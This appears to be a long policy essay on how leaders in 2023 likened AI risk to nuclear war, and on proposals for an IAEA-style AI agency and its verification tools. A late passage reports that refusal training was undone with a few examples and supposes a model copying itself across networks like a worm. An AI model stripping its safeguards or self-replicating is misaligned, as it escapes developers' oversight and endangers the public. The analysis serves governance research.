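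Neither reason depends on AI being like a nuclear weapon. Many international bodies combine expertise with a little authority, and Guterres did not mention inspecting laboratories or counting chips. He also told the same reporters that it was "practically impossible" to set fixed rules for a field that moved so quickly, because norms written today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He seems to have wanted a permanent body with enough expertise to keep up with the companies. He complained that states and international organisations found it difficult to compete with the platforms in scientific and technical knowledge.

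The idea of a UN agency for AI may have come partly from the industry. When a CBS reporter mentioned OpenAI's proposal for one, Guterres replied that the company's chief executive had recently met senior UN managers. But he said only that people had discussed such an agency "on different platforms", so the transcript does not show who persuaded him.

Five weeks later, on 18 July, the Security Council held its first debate on AI, at Britain's request. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres said that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" ahead, but he did not repeat the claim that AI was on a par with nuclear war. He also called the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons "deeply alarming". This remark concerns a causal link, the fear that AI might make nuclear war more likely. He asked states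 to agree that people must always keep control of nuclear weapons, a request especially relevant to the council because all five permanent members have them.

He also said that, unlike nuclear material, AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace", which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy an agency that tracks uranium. His list of models had grown, and he welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (which sets standards for air travel) or the IPCC. The IAEA has inspectors while the IPCC only assesses research, so offering either as a model left open what the new body would do.

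In July, Guterres argued for UN action mostly on legal and historical grounds. He said that states had responded to earlier disruptive technologies with rules, treaties and agencies, and that the UN Charter's concern for "succeeding generations" gave the organisation a mandate to deal with long-term global risks. "AI poses just such a risk", he added, this time without attributing the view to anyone. The Charter's phrase is about saving those generations from war, so Guterres was asking states to extend to AI a duty they had first accepted about war. This was a more considered use of the comparison than the sentence in June.

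### Von der Leyen and Sunak quote the statement

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, was the first of these leaders to use the statement's exact words. In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September, she told members not to underestimate "the very real threats" from AI, said that hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts had recently issued a warning, and read their statement out in full. She did not add that the danger was remote or that experts disagreed.

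She did not explain it either. She went on to say that AI was a general technology with a vast range of civilian and military uses, and that the time for guiding it was running out. She then set out three "pillars". The first was the AI Act, which the Commission had already proposed and Parliament was considering. Under the second, she called for a body similar to the IPCC to study both the risks of AI and "its benefits for humanity". It would include technology companies as well as scientists and independent experts.

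Von der Leyen's third pillar was innovation, and she announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to start-ups to train AI models. Anyone who took the quoted sentence as a guide to policy would at least have asked whether more training was wise, but she did not raise the question. Small companies' models may well be harmless, in which case the plan does not contradict the sentence. The quotation made the subject sound urgent but supported none of her three proposals in particular. The law was under way before the signatories wrote their sentence, her case for a panel rested on what the IPCC had done for climate policy, and the supercomputers had nothing to do with extinction.

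Sunak relied on the comparison more heavily. He spoke at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he began with the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and fraud. He then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and quoted the statement, which he attributed to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts".

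Immediately after the quotation, he said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen at all. The quotation and the reassurance can both be right, because the public doesn't need to lose sleep over a serious risk if other people are working to prevent it, and "right now" allowed for more worry later.

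Sunak called the danger unlikely but gave two reasons to act on it. The consequences would be "incredibly serious", and leaders had a responsibility to respond when "so many of the biggest developers" were themselves giving the warning. Without the signatories, he would have had only the first reason, which applies to any imaginable disaster. His argument depended on the statement more than any other leader's did that year.

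His officials had been more cautious. The government published its analysis of AI's risks to coincide with the speech, and The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) quoted a paper from the Government Office for Science, which found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI. City AM's *No10* reported that the same officials considered such a threat "highly unlikely", because an AI would have to outpace people's countermeasures and avoid being switched off. Saying that a threat can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim than calling it a global priority. Sunak's description of the risk matched his officials' view, but he relied on the signatories for the reason to act.

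He mainly proposed ways to find out more. He announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks, and said he would propose a global panel of experts, inspired by the IPCC, to write a report on the state of the science. His argument for the institute hardly depended on the risk of extinction. He said that only the companies were testing their models, that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly judge threats to national security.

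Sunak also said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Peter Kyle, then Labour's science spokesman, complained that the government still had no concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models. A defender of Sunak could answer that testing has to come before rules, but Britain was asking AI companies for voluntary access to their models, and governments do not usually handle nuclear weapons that way.

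The Independent correctly reported Sunak's view that reducing the risk from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but wrote in its headline that the risk was on the "same scale". The Center for AI Safety's press office had made the same change in May.

### Harris and King Charles

Kamala Harris, the US vice president, gave a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. She spoke of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and of AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said that people often called these "existential threats" because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity", and that they demanded global action. She did not quote the statement or mention nuclear war, according to the official transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

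She then said that other threats were already doing harm and, to many people, "also feel existential". Her examples were a pensioner who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because facial recognition misidentified him. She asked whether the pensioner's loss was "not existential for him". She concluded that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum" of risk.

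Harris used "existential" for very different harms. A weapon that kills millions would not cause extinction, and the pensioner's loss, however cruel, threatens one life. A government that ignores these distinctions loses one way of deciding what to work on first. She also did not mention losing control of AI, which worried many of the signatories most.

But her political point was fair. Officials answer to people whom AI is harming today, and a summit about hypothetical disasters could easily have ignored them. She called the present harms "additional threats", so she was not denying the larger ones. Her remedies fitted the broader definition. They included a programme for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals, a duty on developers to give the government their safety test results, and an American AI Safety Institute. She also wanted countries to apply existing international rules and write new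 ones, but none of her proposals was modelled on the IAEA or the IPCC.

King Charles opened the summit that day with a video message. Elston (2023), in *King warns of urgent need to ‘combat significant risks of powerful AI’*, quotes him as saying that many of "the greatest thinkers of our age" considered the rise of powerful AI no less significant than electricity, "the splitting of the atom", the World Wide Web or even fire. The comparison concerns AI's importance and includes no estimate of its danger. Splitting the atom led to both power stations and bombs, and most people are glad to have the other things on the list.

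The King mentioned risks to privacy, livelihoods and democracy, and noted predictions that AI could surpass "even human understanding". He compared the danger of AI with that of climate change. After describing how countries were cooperating on the climate, he said they should "similarly address" AI with urgency and unity. He proposed no new body, as one would expect of a constitutional monarch. He evidently still cared about the message in November 2025, when he gave a copy of the speech to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Huang recalled in the BBC's *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers*.

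### Bletchley Park, 2 November

On the summit's second day, Sunak repeated the comparison he had used in June. He said that nobody could be sure and that people in the industry disagreed, but that one could argue AI might be a danger "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war". This was the fullest version of the equivalence claim from any of these leaders, and this time he did not attribute it to anyone, though he hedged it so heavily that it would be hard to prove wrong.

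In *Rishi Sunak warns on Terminator AI threat to nuclear systems*, McElroy (2023) reported Sunak's words accurately, but wrote in the first sentence that Sunak wanted regulation so that AI did not go rogue and cause "pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories had listed these as dangers alongside extinction from AI, whereas McElroy presented them as things AI might cause. Some researchers do worry that AI could cause either one, but Sunak did not mention this in the passage McElroy quoted.

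Von der Leyen also talked about nuclear history that day, and she was the only one of these leaders to draw a definite lesson from it. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she said that AI safety was complex and that experience with other technologies could be a guide. Her example, in the copy kept by LUMSA, a university in Rome, was quantum physics, which had led to both nuclear energy and the atomic bomb. She concluded that the scientific community had to be independent, with a system of "objective scientific checks and balances". This lesson supports having a panel of experts more than an inspectorate, and it doesn't depend on AI being able to kill people. In September, she had instead used other people's fears as a reason to hurry.

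In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak did not mention nuclear war or pandemics. He announced that countries had agreed to the panel inspired by the IPCC and that Yoshua Bengio would lead its first report. He also quoted Stephen Hawking's view that AI was likely to be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity.

### Experts, reassurance and a familiar institution

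| Speaker and date | Comparison | Attributed to | Qualification | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley, 16 May | Printing press or atom bomb | Nobody | The outcome is still open | None |
| Guterres, 12 June | "On a par with the risk of nuclear war" | Scientists and experts | Must not distract from present harm | Agency inspired by the IAEA |
| Guterres, 18 July | No ranking against nuclear war | AI's creators, for existential risk | Risks are "potentially" existential | UN body inspired by the IAEA, the aviation agency or the IPCC |
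| Von der Leyen, 13 September | Exact quotation | Developers, academics and experts | None | Body similar to the IPCC |
| Sunak, 26 October | Exact quotation | Hundreds of AI experts | Unlikely, disputed, no need to lose sleep | AI Safety Institute, and a panel inspired by the IPCC |
| Harris, 1 November | None | Unnamed people, for "existential" | Present harms also feel existential | American AI Safety Institute |
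| King Charles, 1 November | As significant as splitting the atom | "Greatest thinkers" | Great benefits as well | None |
| Sunak, 2 November | "On a scale like pandemics and nuclear war" | Nobody | Disputed and uncertain | Panel inspired by the IPCC |

In his October speech, Sunak cited experts on the danger, told the audience not to panic, and proposed a body resembling one they had heard of. His speech is the clearest example of a pattern that several of the others share in part. Guterres did much the same in June, although he warned against distraction rather than alarm and discussed the agency only when reporters pressed him. Von der Leyen left out the reassurance. Harris cited no experts and did not want a new body modelled on an existing one.

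Each part of the pattern made the subject safer for a politician. In 2016 American officials had little to gain from talking about extinction and might have looked foolish. A leader who quotes hundreds of scientists is only passing on a warning, and can't easily look foolish if it turns out to be wrong. The reassurance is for listeners who would naturally wonder why the government allows companies to build something that might kill everyone. Mentioning a familiar institution suggests that somebody has solved a similar problem before, and saves the speaker from describing how a new institution would work.

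None of these leaders gave their own reasons for thinking that the risk from AI was as great as that of nuclear war. Nearly all the support for the comparison came from the signatories of the statement they quoted, who had not agreed on how great the risk was. Bruce Schneier accepted the comparison with nuclear war but did not think that AI posed a risk of extinction, so Guterres was wrong about at least one signatory when he reported that the experts had called AI an existential threat. The signatories were mostly experts on AI, but comparing its risk with that of nuclear war also requires knowledge of nuclear war. A few signatories had that knowledge, but no leader mentioned them.

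Guterres and Sunak both gave special weight to warnings from the people building the technology. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, so a warning from them is more credible than a reassurance. Sunak could therefore consistently believe developers about the risk while refusing to let them judge the safety of their own products. This reasoning fails if the warning helps the company. McElroy reported fears at the summit of "regulatory capture", in which the leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves, and a firm that expects to do this loses little by saying that its industry needs rules.

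In June, Guterres also said it was interesting that the people at the front of AI development were the first to ask for regulation, but that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean". The statement did not clarify this, because its organisers had deliberately left out remedies. Leaders who accepted the warning had to find a remedy elsewhere, and the nuclear agency that Altman had named to the Senate was one of the few proposed.

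## What would an agency modelled on the nuclear watchdog do?

The IAEA works mainly by auditing countries' stocks of uranium and plutonium, and its inspectors cannot close a reactor or punish anyone. The AI agency that OpenAI proposed in May 2023 would have been more powerful, because it could have restricted the use of AI systems. Later designs differ over whom an agency would inspect and what would happen to a country that refused.

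### The bargain behind the IAEA

The physicist Alvin Weinberg called for nuclear regulation in December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States at first kept nuclear technology secret and almost entirely military. It changed course in the 1950s, when officials saw that shutting out private companies would leave the country behind. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. Eighty-one nations approved its statute in October 1956, and the agency was established in July 1957.

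Article II of the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Countries get assistance with reactors, medicine and research, and in return they let inspectors check how they use it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made safeguards harder to refuse. States without nuclear weapons that joined the treaty promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards, and members may not export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover it.

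The IAEA's safeguards system took a long time to mature. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency's founding. The IAEA now has 178 of the UN's 193 members. An AI agency that developed at the same pace would be of little use if AI outdid experts in most fields within ten years, which OpenAI said in 2023 was possible.

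### How safeguards work

A state without nuclear weapons normally signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which applies to all its nuclear material. Accounting and inspection then follow a continuing cycle, according to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit. A national office measures the material that facilities receive, produce, ship or lose. The government declares its holdings to the IAEA, which sends inspectors to check the declaration.

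Nuclear Engineering International explains that inspectors count fuel rods or containers of powder, take their own measurements, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 1,050. If the inspectors find 1,040, the operator has to explain what happened to the other 10. Small differences are normal because no measurement is exact, so the inspectors must judge whether the gap is too large to be measurement error. Between visits, the agency relies on tamper-proof seals and on cameras it installs at the sites.

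The agency also uses evidence beyond the stocktake. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare a state's own reports with the inspectors' findings and with other information, such as scientific papers, news stories and tips from other governments. A database gathers public material twice a day, and each analyst monitors an assigned group of countries. About once a year the agency judges whether each state is complying. A government that wanted to cheat would have to make its false figures agree with all these sources.

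Even perfect accounts of the nuclear material a state declares cannot reveal a secret factory. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a hidden weapons programme. NTI's history of safeguards (2020) traces the reforms that led from that discovery to the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. According to an IAEA overview, these extra measures let the agency give assurances both that a state has not diverted declared material and that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

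According to a US Department of Energy booklet (2021), the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can report a state that breaks its agreement. The case can then go to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or do nothing. The agency cannot enter a building by force. Iran kept inspectors out of its enrichment plants after its twelve-day war with Israel in 2025. UNB's *IAEA chief says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites under interim deal* reports that the inspectors' return depended on an agreement between Iran and the United States.

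The inspectorate is also small for its task. An older IAEA brochure gives a core staff of just over 275 inspectors for 190 states. This is possible because nuclear material is rare and governments do most of the measuring themselves.

### States that already have nuclear weapons

The IAEA has the least access in the countries with the most dangerous material. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. Each has a "voluntary offer" agreement that covers civilian material and sites, as the Arms Control Association explains. These agreements do not allow the IAEA to inspect the five states' warheads, limit how many they build or make them disarm. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, have put particular civilian facilities under safeguards and do not let the agency inspect the rest.

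The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, are both among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. An agency overseeing the most advanced AI would have to start with them, whereas the IAEA concentrates on countries without nuclear weapons. Its success in auditing a Japanese or Brazilian fuel plant is therefore weak evidence that either country would open its best AI laboratories to foreign inspectors.

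### OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

Altman published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever on 22 May 2023, six days after his Senate testimony and eight days before the release of the 2023 statement. They suggested that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by joining a government-run project or by agreeing to limit how fast AI's abilities grew each year. They also wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, and that researchers had to learn how to make superintelligence safe, which nobody yet knew how to do.

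The agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or resources, such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether a developer was meeting safety standards. It could also restrict how widely the developer deployed a system and set the level of security around it. Altman and his colleagues thought that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable. Companies could first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then apply them before an international body existed.

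Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The three wrote that existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that treating them like superintelligence would draw attention away from the real danger. The agency would focus on existential risk and leave issues such as what an AI should be allowed to say to individual countries. This suited OpenAI, whose products in 2023 would all have been exempt. But a high threshold was sensible whatever the motive, because an international body with a few hundred inspectors could not have supervised every start-up.

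The agency OpenAI proposed resembles the IAEA less than its name suggests. IAEA inspectors check whether any nuclear material is missing, while the AI inspectors would have to decide whether a machine was safe, a harder question that OpenAI admitted was still open. They could also hold back a product, which no IAEA inspector can do. But the proposal gives the agency no duty like the IAEA's to spread the technology to poorer countries, and it sets no penalty for a state that keeps inspectors out.

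The three authors rejected the idea of stopping superintelligence, partly because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. But an agency with authority over every project above a threshold would also need to find the secret ones. This would be easier than enforcing a ban, since developers who could get permission would have less reason to hide, though it would require many of the same tools.

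OpenAI's proposal names synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms, alongside nuclear energy as an example of a technology so risky that society could not wait for an accident before acting. The pair resembles the nuclear war and pandemics named in the later 2023 statement. But nuclear energy and synthetic biology are useful, so it makes sense to license them rather than only try to prevent them, as with nuclear war. The comparison therefore left room for a company to go on building AI. The proposal's only model for an institution came from nuclear energy, not biology.

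### Certifying countries instead of laboratories

Researchers had suggested a global AI regulator before OpenAI did. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, which would start as a forum for debate and might later gain powers to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. In July 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues considered a milder body in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which would set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor compliance. They noted that some people wanted inspections of large data centres, which would be only "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards".

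*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out the most detailed alternative that year. Written by twelve people from universities, research groups and Microsoft, it cited the 2023 statement as evidence that the risks might be catastrophic, but quoted only the first half, leaving out pandemics and nuclear war. It also used less dramatic models: the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

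The International AI Organization (IAIO) proposed by Trager and colleagues would certify jurisdictions (countries or other areas with their own laws) rather than companies. National regulators would oversee the laboratories, and the IAIO would check whether each country's rules and enforcement met a common minimum. The researchers thought this would worry the leading countries less, because foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn industrial secrets. A country without the staff to monitor its own firms could ask the IAIO to do it.

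The penalty for breaking the rules would be lost trade. If the IAIO refused to certify a country because it let its companies train dangerous models without supervision, certified countries would stop importing goods made with its AI, and could stop selling it specialised chips. A certified country that kept trading with it in these goods could lose its own certificate. In most international agreements each member is tempted to leave enforcement to the others, but here members would have to conspire to avoid enforcing the rules. The strength of the threat depends on who joins first. If the United States stayed out, everyone else would have to give up American AI, which few governments would dare to do.

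The IAIO would also exclude AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies and thought military arms control would take longer. They may be right about both, but the IAEA exists largely to stop civilian material from reaching the military, and the IAIO would not attempt the equivalent for AI.

### Belfield's four institutions

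Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, defended the atomic model a year later. Belfield complained that the people who proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023 had not offered a substantive plan, which made the idea easy to criticise. Belfield's paper describes four institutions, each of which would reward participants with access to advanced chips.

The first is domestic regulation. A company planning to train a model with more than about 10²⁶ operations would have to notify its government, and might later have to make a case that the training was safe, as builders of nuclear power plants must. The second is an International AI Agency, which would harmonise these national rules, check compliance and share the benefits of AI. Like the IAEA with nuclear energy, it would aim to promote advanced AI as well as make it safe. Unlike the IAIO, it would monitor individual companies and data centres,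 and might eventually inspect them itself.

A Secure Chips Agreement would do for this agency what the NPT did for the IAEA. Members would not export large numbers of the best chips to any country that failed to meet the agency's standards. Because chips go out of date within a few years, a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long. Belfield's fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the largest models.

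Belfield compares training an AI to enriching uranium, since both use large, expensive equipment to turn a scarce input into something powerful. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear supplies, because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that the main nuclear export group restricts. If trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and need 5 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide.

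A registry would record each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. To check that a chip had not been smuggled abroad, an inspector could send it a coded message and time the reply, because replies from farther away take longer. Chips would also need regular electronic permission, without which they would slow down or stop. Physical inspections for tampering would come last and might cover only a random selection of chips.

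The plan assumes that the best AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute in a few places. Belfield admits that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced that need or training could be spread across many sites. He thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of espionage fears and China's objections to existing chip controls. The IAEA would have been a very different organisation without the Soviet Union, and an agency of allies could not tell its members what their main rival was building.

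Belfield had counted an American executive order among the national rules to build on, but by September 2025 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) was calling it a "former" order. The paper borrows from the nuclear regime for a different purpose, a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run above a set limit. It mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible first limit, a tenth of Belfield's threshold, which experts would revise as developers learned to do more with less compute. The tools are much the same as Belfield's, including registries, checks on buyers and limits built into chips. But the proposal leaves out the IAEA's task of promoting the technology, which is the main thing the agency offers a country in return for inspections.

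### Which IAEA functions have a counterpart?

Krawec's study covers 24 of the IAEA's verification tools, assessing whether AI has an equivalent of each and how feasible that would be. It takes no position on whether the world should have an IAEA for AI. Krawec discusses three equivalents in detail. A public database of AI news, research and chip shipments is highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies is moderately feasible, and they already publish some information about new models. A compulsory list of all the hardware in each data centre, the equivalent of a nuclear inventory, has low feasibility because no existing authority could demand it.

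The ratings suggest that the easiest tools to copy are those that need no agency. The table adds the other proposals.

| IAEA function | Proposed counterpart for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting safeguards standards | Common safety tests and security levels | A reliable test for whether superintelligence is safe |
| Declarations by states | Notice of large training runs, hardware lists | An authority that can demand them |
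| Material accounting | Registry of advanced chips, records of compute | A way to account for copies of a trained model |
| Seals and cameras | Location checks and limits built into chips | Chips with these features in general use |
| Inspections | Data centre audits and tests of models | Agreed access that protects trade secrets |
| Search for undeclared activity | Tracking of energy use, chip sales and public information | A right of access like that in the Additional Protocol |
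| Referral to the Security Council | None in OpenAI's plan; loss of trade or chips for Trager and colleagues and for Belfield | Major powers willing to apply the penalty |
| Help with peaceful uses | Shared access and benefits in Belfield's plan, none in OpenAI's | Agreement on what to share |

Material accounting has the weakest counterpart in AI. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by comparing the stock with the records, because removing some leaves less behind. A registry can likewise show that 10,000 chips arrived at a data centre and are still there, but someone can copy a model onto a disk and take it away without removing anything from the stock.

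### Who has backed the idea since 2023?

Altman promoted the model on a world tour in June 2023, and Guterres said that month that he favoured such an agency. Belfield also lists the Pope and the Elders, a group of retired statesmen, among its supporters that year. Altman later became less enthusiastic. Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reports that in 2025 he warned that regulating AI too tightly could hold America back in the AI race.

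Altman returned to the idea on 19 February 2026, at an international AI summit in New Delhi. AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) quotes him as expecting that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", able to respond quickly as circumstances changed. In the remarks AFP reported, he spoke of coordination rather than the inspections and audits he had proposed in 2023. His example of a danger was freely available biology models that might help people create new pathogens. An agency that inspected large data centres might detect such a model during training, but it could do little once people had downloaded it.

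Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, though they disagreed about Washington's role. Hassabis modelled his body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers and investment firms regulate themselves, rather than on the nuclear watchdog. By September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A body of this kind could begin without a treaty, which may be its main attraction, but it would have no authority over a Chinese laboratory.

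OpenAI still wanted an international approach, and on 21 September it called for an American-led coalition to coordinate standards (Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026)). Two days later Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, to which the IAEA refers its most serious cases. Amodei said that AI, if managed badly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate reports of accidents, and secure channels for sharing them (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)).

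On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This gave them a possible measure, which their 2023 proposal for an authority had lacked, but there was still no authority to apply it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

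The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has spoken about AI in other contexts. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reported that he opened the agency's first symposium on AI and nuclear energy, which covered electricity for data centres and the use of AI in reactors. In April 2026, as a candidate to succeed Guterres, he told The Delegates Lounge (2026), a podcast about the UN, how his experience at the agency would affect his approach to governing AI.

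No state appears to have put forward a draft statute for an AI agency like the IAEA. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) took the United States' endorsement of the New Delhi summit declaration as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. But on 22 September, the day before Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council, President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. He said that America was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

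## Where does the nuclear comparison fail, and what do its defenders answer?

A president who rejects global regulation can stop an AI agency for political reasons, but since 2023 specialists have raised other objections that would hold even if every government wanted such an agency. In a 2023 essay for CIRSD, a policy centre in Belgrade, Backovsky and Bryson noted that the AI ethics experts Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury had joined Altman in calling for a body like the IAEA, while nuclear experts, including Ian Stewart, argued against it. The nuclear experts mainly objected that inspection had worked for uranium for reasons that do not apply to AI.

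### A danger nobody has demonstrated

Two weeks after Guterres said he favoured such an agency, Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, pointed out that states built the nuclear system after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown how destructive and indiscriminate the weapons were. Fear of nuclear war was one of the main reasons for founding the IAEA. They wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. But they said AI was already harming ethnic minorities and people in developing countries, and that a country that relied on it to run essential infrastructure would be vulnerable, though not in a way that threatened the species.

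Hiroshima showed that one bomb could destroy a city, but it did not show that nuclear war could cause human extinction. Afina and Lewis cite calculations that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation, whereas Vermeer's team at RAND thought that humanity would probably survive the use of all 12,000 existing weapons. If the team is right, extinction by nuclear war is hypothetical, as extinction by AI is, and states founded the IAEA out of fear of a lesser disaster.

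Waiting for a demonstration would also have been a poor rule in the 1940s. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and soon understood that a bomb was possible, years before anyone tested one. Several of the studies Hatz reviewed concern this period, because researchers who expect superintelligence think they are living in a similar one. In one study, Katja Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret and to warn governments, and found that he had limited success at best. But Szilárd could calculate roughly how much energy a chain reaction would release. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a system would escape control, so the early warnings about the bomb had a stronger basis than the early warnings about AI.

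Since June 2023 researchers have learned more about what AI can do than about whether it could kill everyone. At the Bletchley summit that November, governments recognised the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm" (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*), but experiments are better evidence than a declaration. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) describes several that tested the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. In 2024 researchers undid that training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Britain's AI Security Institute later reported that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. If Brent and McKelvey are right that current models make biological weapons easier to develop, the weakness of these safeguards matters a great deal.

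There is less evidence of actual large-scale harm. Polls described in *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, found no detectable rise in cyber incidents among American adults between June and September 2026, after Anthropic released its powerful model Claude Fable 5. Such polls would miss most attacks on companies and power grids, and they don't cover the months that followed. Afina and Lewis's sentence looks dated on catastrophe, because evidence of dangerous abilities has built up. It holds up better on extinction, since the systems assessed in the International AI Safety Report of 2026 could not yet cause a loss of human control.

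### Routes from AI to destruction

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, wrote that one might argue that both nuclear weapons and AI could destroy the world, but that it is much less clear how AI would do so. He said that many people imagined an AI taking over nuclear weapons, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, but that nobody had yet established a credible path to such destruction. He wanted the search for such paths to continue.

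RAND's study two years later was part of that search. It gave people more information than Stewart had in 2023, though much less than the nuclear experts had about bombs. Vermeer still considered pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom", as he put it in Scientific American.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how harm might spread beyond anyone's control. A model could design a new pathogen, and people could then share the design widely without needing the model. A model that pursued its own goals might copy itself from network to network like a computer worm, perhaps before its developer released it. Both are plausible ways for a disaster to begin, but neither explains how everyone would die.

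Stewart also concluded from nuclear history that states act together only after they agree on what a danger is and that it is credible. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote the paper with Sastry, thinks some of that agreement already exists. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he observes that people generally do not want AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easy to build, so countries might settle on minimum standards against those two dangers while disagreeing about much else. But Stewart was asking for agreement that the danger could really happen, and governments are further from that than from agreeing that it would be bad.

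### Plutonium leaves traces, and software can be copied

A nuclear bomb requires special materials such as plutonium or uranium enriched above 90 per cent. Afina and Lewis stress that a country that cannot obtain these materials cannot build a bomb, and that inspectors can detect even the tiniest traces of them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect some distance away. A network of 300 stations that monitors the world for nuclear explosions detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI.

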